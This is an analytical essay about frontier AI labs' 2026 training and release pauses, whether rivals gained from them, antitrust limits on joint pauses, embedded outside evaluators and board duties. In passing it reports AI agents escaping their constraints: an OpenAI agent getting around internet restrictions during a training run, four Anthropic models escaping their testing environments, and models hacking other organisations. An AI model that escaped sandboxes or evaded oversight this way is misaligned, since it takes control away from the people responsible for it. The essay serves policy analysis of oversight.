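The pauses of 2026, regardless of who ordered them, are the best evidence so far on displacement at the frontier. One question is whether competitors filled the gap, by releasing something as good or taking the lead while a lab held back. A separate question is whether they sped up because it held back, since a competitor can fill the gap just by keeping to its old plan.

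### Mythos, February to June

Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release for about four months. According to Tech Trenches, the company announced the model in April, calling it too dangerous for the public, and an unauthorised group got access the same day. Anthropic kept selling its Opus models in the meantime. Amodei thinks Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back.

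If he is right, competitors undid less of this restraint than it might seem. The hold lost Anthropic much of its lead but not all of it, so presumably no competitor had released a model equal to Mythos by June. In that case, the hold delayed the public's access to that level of capability by the full four months. It did not delay Anthropic's own research.

The estimate is also Amodei's own, from a post defending the company's record. Outsiders can't check it without knowing what competitors had in their labs at the time. No competitor seems to have withheld a model in response.

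In 2022, Anthropic held back the first Claude, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT first. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* puts the likely cost to Anthropic in the billions of dollars. Yet by some measures Claude 3 was the most capable public model when Anthropic released it in March 2024. So a lab can lose a market for a long time and still return to the technical frontier within about a year and a half, at least at the pace of AI progress in those years.

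### OpenAI, August to November

On 18 August, a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning follows pretraining and trains models by trial and reward, and the pause covered the part that prepares them for customers. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, but it still began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to its first customers on 3 September.

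The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent got around its internet restrictions during a training run. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, but set no date.

On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The decision covered only that model, and customers kept access to the older GPT-6 Astra.

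Two of OpenAI's competitors released at least six new models in the seven weeks after OpenAI shelved its own. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down.

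Outsiders can't tell whether competitors filled a gap when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because that depends on how good the model was. If Neon would have beaten it anyway, shelving it didn't lower OpenAI's rank. Otherwise, OpenAI gave up first place in coding, at least for a while.

Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. This is plausible, but their essay also asked for rules that would bind their competitors too. Holding back may also have reduced OpenAI's access to capital. OpenAI has said it won't go public this year while it continues its safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Anthropic, by contrast, listed in November. OpenAI can still raise money privately, so it has delayed only one kind of funding.

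### Anthropic, November to January

Anthropic announced several restraints on 30 November. It moved pretraining to January, or later if its safety and security work wasn't ready, and adopted the 14-day rule on using new models for capabilities research. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model as well.

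Smaller research projects continued, and so did sales of existing products. The reassignment of staff may be the more lasting setback, because a training run can restart in January but the people who moved may not return to their old jobs. Anthropic first moved people to safety work mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that several of its most senior leaders in capabilities research are now following them.

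The 14-day rule probably slows research only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes them 10% faster than the old one does, they lose a little over one day of research by using the old one for another 14 days. If the new model makes them 50% faster, they lose nearly five days. Exempt safety work can start as soon as Anthropic approves a model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, so some of the benefit comes without a wait. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the period may grow.

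By early December, no other lab seemed to have matched any of this. OpenAI published its principles on superintelligence but announced no new delay. Google appeared to be doing the opposite. Constantin reports that a day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's recent leap to self-improvement, the process the 14-day rule is meant to slow. A few days is little time to respond, but competitors could have read about the delay in Anthropic's prospectus from 26 October.

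Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45 on 30 November, but the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Investors already knew about a delay from the prospectus and had bought the shares anyway. The shares were up about 8% in early trading, so roughly half of the rise came later in the day. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it.

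Other parts of the essay also moved prices. Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helped it write faster, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the session, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Some investors may have bought Anthropic for that reason.

| Step | What stopped | What competitors did meanwhile | Did one match it? | What the lab lost or gained |
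|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, February to June | General release of one model | At least one caught up part of the way, on Amodei's account | No sign of it | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | Some reinforcement learning in August; most work on its most capable models in September | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 | Not at the time; Anthropic delayed its own training weeks later | A competitive cost of unknown size; no public share price |
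| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Release of one model | Google released four models and Anthropic two | No sign of it | Possibly first place in coding, which Google now claims |
| Anthropic's delay, November to January | Pretraining, new general releases, some internal use | Google released Gemini 4 Neon; OpenAI published principles | Not by early December | Shares up 15.9% on the day; any loss of rank would come later |

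The effect on revenue is the largest unknown. Amodei says the company has given up revenue many times, but any sales lost to the pretraining delay won't show until well into 2027.

### What six weeks costs at Anthropic's current speed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. That pace makes six weeks a larger sacrifice. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

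METR measured progress on an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's overall estimate is that progress has been twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

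Six weeks of work at Anthropic is equivalent to about eight weeks at the old pace at the low end of that range, and 18 weeks at the high end.

The estimate may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, according to METR's own caveats as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't properly check the calculation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but thought that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other labs a roadmap (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development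 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

How much ground a lab loses in a pause also depends on how fast its competitors are moving. Suppose Anthropic has doubled its pace of progress and then stops completely for six weeks. A competitor still working at the old pace gains six weeks' worth of progress at that pace, and Anthropic wins it back within six weeks of restarting at double speed. If the competitor has also doubled its pace, it gains twelve weeks' worth, and Anthropic can't win any of it back just by returning to double speed.

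METR measured only Anthropic, so it's unclear which case is closer to the truth, though the second seems quite possible. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", and OpenAI reports strong progress towards building an AI researcher. The real loss should be smaller in both cases because Anthropic hasn't stopped completely.

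METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. AI mostly helps human researchers and doesn't yet replace them. A lab that delays one large training run still has those researchers and the models they already use, so it keeps most of what made it fast, though it has to wait longer for the next, better model.

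### Did the delay happen?

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check the dates, and also points out that Anthropic's products arrived on time. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out two weeks after the company told investors about the delay and ten days before it listed. The newsletter adds that Anthropic gave up four months with Mythos and mentioned this only in a post months later, but accompanied the six-week delay with an essay and a proposal for a law.

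When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether the pause was just part of the normal cycle. A lab that has finished pretraining some models might spend the next weeks on their later training anyway and call that a delay.

METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic whose training runs ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, so the company had plenty of recent models to work on in November. This fits Archimedes' suspicion, but it fits a real delay equally well, since a lab that finishes models this often could also have been ready to start another.

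Anthropic probably did delay something for safety reasons. It told investors about the delay before the original start date, at some legal risk. If the training run had slipped for technical reasons, Anthropic would have been misleading investors about why. Over 100 employees are changing jobs, and they would notice if training carried on as usual. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thinks someone would blow the whistle. The length of the delay is much less certain, because "November" could mean a firm scheduled date or a hope that the run would be ready by then.

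The 14-day rule is harder to verify than the delay. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei doesn't say that anyone will check the two weeks, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record. The exemption for safety work could hide a violation even from employees. OpenAI's pauses are also hard to verify, since outsiders can't see its training runs, but they are easier to believe because each followed an incident or test result that OpenAI had reason to keep quiet about.

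### The promise that OpenAI did match

Competitors responded very differently when Anthropic offered a less demanding measure. On 12 September, Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, with desks, access badges and company laptops, regardless of what others did. Altman quickly called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, the White House Accord included a request for similar steps.

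Letting in an outside evaluator doesn't delay a model or send customers elsewhere, though the evaluator sees secrets and may find problems that the lab then has to fix. OpenAI could make the promise without weakening its competitive position, and refusing would have looked bad the week after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning. This is the "race to the top" working roughly as Amodei describes it. It also fits the displacement argument, whose supporters would expect labs to copy each other's safety measures when doing so sacrifices little, but not when it sacrifices a lot.

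OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI's parent company also quickly offered general support for Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. Google then released four models in about five weeks. Those releases don't necessarily contradict its support, because Google backed a slowdown that everyone would join, and nobody else had joined one yet.

The value of OpenAI's promise depends on how much access it gives. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies make such measures concrete and public, outside auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a separate project, which gives an idea of what evaluators with good access can learn and how much a company can stop them from publishing.

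### Why these episodes can't prove cause

In all four cases at least one competitor kept advancing, but the dates don't show that this was a response to the restraint. A frontier model takes months to train and test, so Google must have planned most of its Gemini 4 releases before OpenAI shelved anything on 28 September. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause, far too soon to be a reaction. Both companies may have gained from OpenAI's restraint, but they would probably have released the same models without it.

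The pauses also overlapped. OpenAI was still dealing with its September problems when Anthropic decided to delay pretraining, and Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on LessWrong, reckons that the two labs lost about the same amount of time. If so, Anthropic hardly fell behind OpenAI, and Google gained on both. Both labs had similar reasons to slow down whatever the other did, so Anthropic was not necessarily following OpenAI's example, as a player in a stag hunt would. By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. Anthropic also had its own reason to slow down. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold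 for automated research.

These cases may also be skewed by selection, because labs choose when to hold back and may do it when it harms them least. Anthropic withheld Mythos while it had a lead of several months, and it announced the pretraining delay after new products had gone on sale and the listing had raised its money. Estimates based on such episodes would understate how much restraint would hurt a lab in a tight race with no cash to spare. With only four cases, there is no good way to correct for this.

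The most useful missing evidence is competitors' own schedules from before and after they learned of a pause. Anthropic's prospectus, which disclosed its delay, became public on 26 October. If Google had planned to release Neon in mid-December and moved it up to 18 November after reading about the delay, that would be strong evidence that restraint by one lab speeds up another. If Google had already planned the November date in September, it didn't speed up, although Neon could still have won customers who were waiting for Anthropic's next model. Records of how a competitor divided its computing power would also help, since a lab that wanted to exploit a pause would probably start by moving chips to its next training run.

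To find out which lab won the customers, you would need data on individual customers' spending. Large buyers often use several labs' models, so a company that sells access to all of them could check whether spending moved to Google in the weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It could also check whether customers who had asked for that model moved more of their spending than others did. Total revenue wouldn't show this, because in a fast-growing market a lab's revenue can grow even as it loses share. Hiring records could show whether Anthropic's reassigned researchers left for competitors.

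Release dates are a poor guide to who is ahead, so somebody would also have to score the withheld models on the same tests as the released ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that on public models alone you could still argue that progress hadn't sped up, apart from one jump at Mythos, but not after METR added Anthropic's unreleased models. A lab could therefore seem to lose the lead during a pause while staying ahead internally, or seem to keep it after a competitor had privately overtaken it.

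Labs won't publish most of this, for the reasons Anthropic gave for its redactions. But an evaluator embedded at Google could report whether the company had changed its schedule after 26 October without publishing the schedule.

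## Whether rival labs' boards could hold back together

Competitors can't take advantage of a delay if they are delaying too, so several boards acting together could slow the race even though one board can't. In the US, though, an agreement between competitors to produce less is one of the clearest violations of antitrust law.

### Why a joint pause resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se", meaning a court condemns them without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to limit output, because a cartel can raise prices just by selling less.

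Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause takes the form of an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court that saw it that way would find it illegal per se. The labs could reply that courts sometimes set the per se rule aside for arrangements they have little experience with, an exception that Felstead (2025) discusses in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

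Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from a lab.

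A company's lawyers may advise against a joint pause even if they expect to win an antitrust case. Customers can sue for three times their losses, state attorneys general can sue separately, and the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes. Written commitments, notices between labs, compliance checks and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but they would also make it easier to attack in court because they document an agreement.

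Six days after Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (under its newer name, SpaceXAI) without waiting for a written agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

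The plaintiffs have to show that the labs agreed to slow down, not just that their leaders favoured doing so. Companies can lawfully react to what competitors say in public, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement. The labs' busy release schedules that autumn should help their defence. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had confirmed several weeks of safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which gives the plaintiffs evidence beyond the leaders' similar speeches.

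### Whether to wait for the government

Amodei's September essay set out a plan in three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every lab lets them in, as Anthropic has already promised to do.
2. **Coordination between democracies' labs.** They agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

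According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei thinks the easiest global agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks shared testing before release would be harder, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, and a full pause hardest.

Boards could take part in the second step, but Amodei writes that some forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". He wants the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety, and Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

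Altman and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Altman is probably right that labs can already compare safety tests and discuss accidents, and Amodei is probably right that they can't safely agree to limit how fast they develop AI. OpenAI's approach doesn't solve the harder problem, because competitors can discuss safety for months without any of them slowing down.

An antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thinks they want to protect themselves from new competitors. The labs approached both Congress and regulators anyway, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid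 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a way to organise safety talks without an exemption.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts considered how the law should treat labs that agree to slow down for safety. Most of the panel opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One member warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. That is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow, but guidance doesn't stop customers or states from suing.

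### Designs that carry less legal risk

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models while somebody investigates, and everyone resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. Felstead compares four versions of the scheme, shown in the first three rows and the last row of this table. The other two rows show alternatives.

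| Design | What the labs agree with each other | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing | Low | Any lab can carry on |
| Pausing contract | To stop work when a competitor's model fails | High | A court could find it illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Nothing directly; each signs with an auditor who can tell them all to pause | Fairly high | One lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
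| Standards body | Tests and safeguards, but no dates | Fairly low | It doesn't slow a lab that passes |
| Agreement sponsored by the government | Whatever officials approve | Low, if they follow the statute | It needs a willing president |
| Legal requirement | Nothing | None | It needs legislation |

The labs are already working on a standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. A standard could set the tests a model must pass before release, and each board would then decide separately how to comply. A lab with a dangerous model would have to release it later, without any lab having promised a competitor to delay.

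The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives standards bodies and joint research ventures some protection. Courts must judge standards work and joint research under the rule of reason, and if the groups notify the government in advance, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual losses. But the Act doesn't protect the companies that take part in a standards body. It also excludes agreements that restrict how members of a research venture market or supply their products, so it probably wouldn't cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses with a time limit and a specific safety trigger.

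A government request alone would protect the labs from antitrust law less than they might expect. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that companies in an oil cartel weren't immune just because officials had known about it and tolerated it. The Defense Production Act offers more protection by letting the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement can cite it as a defence in an antitrust case. Officials used the Act during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. Nobody has tried to use it to slow a technology down, and Trump, who has vowed not to "stifle" AI, seems unlikely to try.

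Boards could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states how it would respond to a specific plan. If the department objected, the directors would at least learn which part of the plan was the problem. Labs can also lobby together for a binding law, because antitrust law protects joint petitions to the government even when the result would reduce competition.

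### One director on several boards

A public-interest director who served on several labs' boards would know each lab's plans and could urge all of them to slow down. But Section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids most such arrangements, known as interlocking directorates. The same person can't be a director or officer of two competing corporations if both have more than roughly $50 million in capital and retained profits, and no one has to prove that the overlap did any harm.

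The usual remedy is resignation. In 2009, during an FTC inquiry, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, left Apple's board, and Arthur Levinson, who sat on both boards, left Google's. All the large labs or their parent companies far exceed the size limit. The law exempts small overlaps, such as when the competing products bring in less than 2% of either company's sales. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so one person could conceivably serve on the boards of both Meta and Anthropic, but not of both Anthropic and OpenAI. The overlap between OpenAI's two boards is lawful because a parent and its subsidiary don't compete.

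Having one body appoint a different person to each lab's board might not solve the problem. The antitrust agencies argue that an organisation can break section 8 through "deputies" who represent it on competing boards, although the courts haven't fully settled this. A trust that chose directors for both Anthropic and OpenAI would have a better defence if it left them alone after appointing them. But then the trust couldn't coordinate a slowdown, which would be its purpose.

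A federal agency would be in a stronger position. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the antitrust laws don't apply to the US Postal Service because it is part of the federal government. If Congress let officials fill a board seat at every lab, as it did at Comsat, the appointing agency would probably be exempt for the same reason. It would still have to appoint a different person to each board unless Congress also changed section 8.

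Directors of different labs can meet, but they can't freely share what they learn because they owe their own companies confidentiality. Felstead also warns that swapping information such as planned release dates could help competitors coordinate without a formal deal, though he thinks sharing incident reports and methods for testing models is unlikely to cause serious trouble. With their companies' permission, a director at OpenAI could therefore tell one at Anthropic how a model escaped from a test, but revealing that OpenAI's next training run starts in March would be much riskier.

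That restriction covers much of the information directors would need to slow down together. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) concludes that labs need a third party to pass safety information between them, because sharing it directly risks breaking antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already runs a voluntary exchange for such information, though it has published few details of how the exchange works.

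### Promises that depend on competitors

A board can promise publicly, without making an agreement, to hold back if named competitors do the same. Two well-known statements by labs come close to this kind of conditional commitment.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern about a late race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The clause was still in the Charter when Felstead analysed it in 2025, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have ever said that a competitor met the conditions.

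The Charter doesn't say who decides whether a project is close or careful enough. OpenAI's directors would need to see the competitor's internal test results to estimate its chances, and its safety work to decide whether it deserved help. They would also have a strong incentive to conclude that it didn't. The clause is hardest to apply when two labs are level, because each can sincerely believe that it is safer and should be the one to finish. The clause also creates a legal problem, because OpenAI could stop competing on its own but would need the other lab's consent to start helping, and the two would then have an agreement that reduces competition.

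Anthropic published the other statement on 4 June 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic was the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In the essay, quoted by Felstead, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

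"We expect that we would" is a prediction, which is weaker than the Charter's "we commit". But Anthropic's version covers the case that matters most, a close race, and doesn't require the company to give up and help a competitor. Both statements depend on facts that only the competitor has. Without proof of those facts, a cautious board would never decide that its condition had been met, while a trusting one might pause as its competitor carried on in secret. A 2023 open letter asking every lab to pause for six months collected tens of thousands of signatures. Felstead suggests that no lab paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

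### What embedded evaluators can see

Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in labs, which he calls the key step for verifying any promise about pace. He compares them to banking supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the lab trains them.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work under this arrangement. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices.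 It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted information.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. A competitor's board would have good reason to trust METR's word about a pause more than Accenture's.

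OpenAI's pilot, announced on 16 November, is narrower. It involves four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each one examines:

- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Apollo Research is checking whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- Goodfire is analysing models during training.
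- Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

The assessors can use source code, training data and unfinished versions of models when an evaluation requires them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the limits on its work. But if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages (HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

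Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Google, Meta and xAI promised an outside auditor or evaluator when they signed the White House Accord, a looser commitment than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

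### Proof without trade secrets

An evaluator needs to publish very little to confirm a pause. Competitors would learn nothing about a lab's methods from a statement that it started no training run above a certain size between 30 November and 15 January. The evaluator would have to check how the lab used its computing power, and Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it can show evaluators but not the public.

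Competing labs have already shared secrets with a single organisation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR published its findings and stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had held back nothing else important to its conclusions. METR was assessing the risk from misaligned AI agents rather than the pace of development, but labs that gave it this access could presumably also trust it with a start date.

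It is harder to prove that a training run didn't happen. An evaluator who sees only selected models can describe those models but can't rule out an undisclosed run, perhaps on rented computers. Under the payoffs in the earlier stag hunt, a board that can't see its competitor's choice should slow down only if it thinks the competitor is at least 41% likely to be slowing down too. Suppose the directors put that chance at 30%, and an evaluator inside the other lab then reports no sign of a secret run. The table shows how much the report should change their estimate, assuming the evaluator never raises a false alarm.

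| Chance that the evaluator would notice a secret run | Chance that the competitor is really slowing, after a clean report | Should the board slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | No |
| 50% | 46% | Yes, narrowly |
| 80% | 68% | Yes |

So an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect, but weak access could make the evaluation useless for this purpose. METR's position at Anthropic is probably closer to the bottom row than that of any assessor at OpenAI, where each has a specific subject to study.

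The evaluator also has to be careful about how it shares the result, because competitors can break antitrust law through a go-between, such as a supplier who carries each one's assurances to the others. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if it privately told one board about the other's schedule, it could appear to be acting as a go-between. A report that everyone can read at the same time is safer, and each board could still decide for itself how to respond.

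Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that its evaluators will certify a delay. Either board could ask for this without consulting a competitor. For example, Anthropic's directors could ask METR to state publicly when the postponed training run begins and whether anyone used a new model for capabilities research during the 14-day wait. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would then have better evidence of a competitor's restraint than it had during OpenAI's own pause in September.

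## How directors should weigh competitive position against safety

Even a board that knows exactly what its competitors are doing has to decide how much of its competitive position to give up for safety. The law leaves directors a lot of room in that choice because it mostly governs the process they use to decide.

### What the law allows

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts apply the business judgment rule. Judges presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal conflict of interest, and won't second-guess a decision that meets those conditions, even if it turns out badly. The presumption can fail, as it did in 1985, when Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company after about two hours' discussion and almost no preparation. Many companies have since adopted charter clauses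 that spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

Directors have a duty to monitor, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Courts usually dismissed such claims until 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court let a case go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety, the company's most important risk. Boeing's directors later settled a similar case over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million.

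A lab's board with no way to hear about models escaping from tests would look a lot like Blue Bell's. Anthropic's directors couldn't claim they weren't told, because the prospectus they signed describes four models that escaped their testing environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. But courts mainly use the duty against boards that overlook lawbreaking, not boards that knowingly accept a business risk. The duty therefore gives directors a strong reason to find out about dangers, but a much weaker one to hold a model back once they know.

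Directors' freedom to give up market position for the sake of outsiders depends on the kind of company. At an ordinary Delaware corporation, they have to connect the sacrifice to shareholders' interests. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the founders of Craigslist, who had openly put serving their community ahead of shareholder value. In 2024 another judge dismissed a claim that Meta's directors should consider the harm Meta does to the other companies its shareholders own. Directors can usually make the connection easily for AI safety, because a serious accident would also hurt the lab's shareholders, and courts seldom question that kind of judgment.

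Directors of a public benefit corporation can put safety first without showing that it benefits shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must weigh outsiders' interests and its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly alongside shareholders' returns. Delaware law treats them as having met this duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. Anthropic's directors could therefore defend either giving up a lead or keeping it.

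In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by rejecting an offer as high as Elon Musk's, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to control the site. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern. But the Twitter example probably exaggerates the limits on ordinary directors who want to delay a model, since directors have much less freedom when they sell a company than when they run it.

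Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. At a listed company, those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 30 November, about 18,800 shares would have been enough. A small group of investors could therefore sue over too much caution or too little, although they would probably lose if the directors had studied the question properly. Someone harmed by a model could sue Anthropic for damages but couldn't challenge how its board balanced the three interests. OpenAI's directors have a simpler duty, because on safety questions they must consider only the company's mission.

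### What Anthropic told its investors

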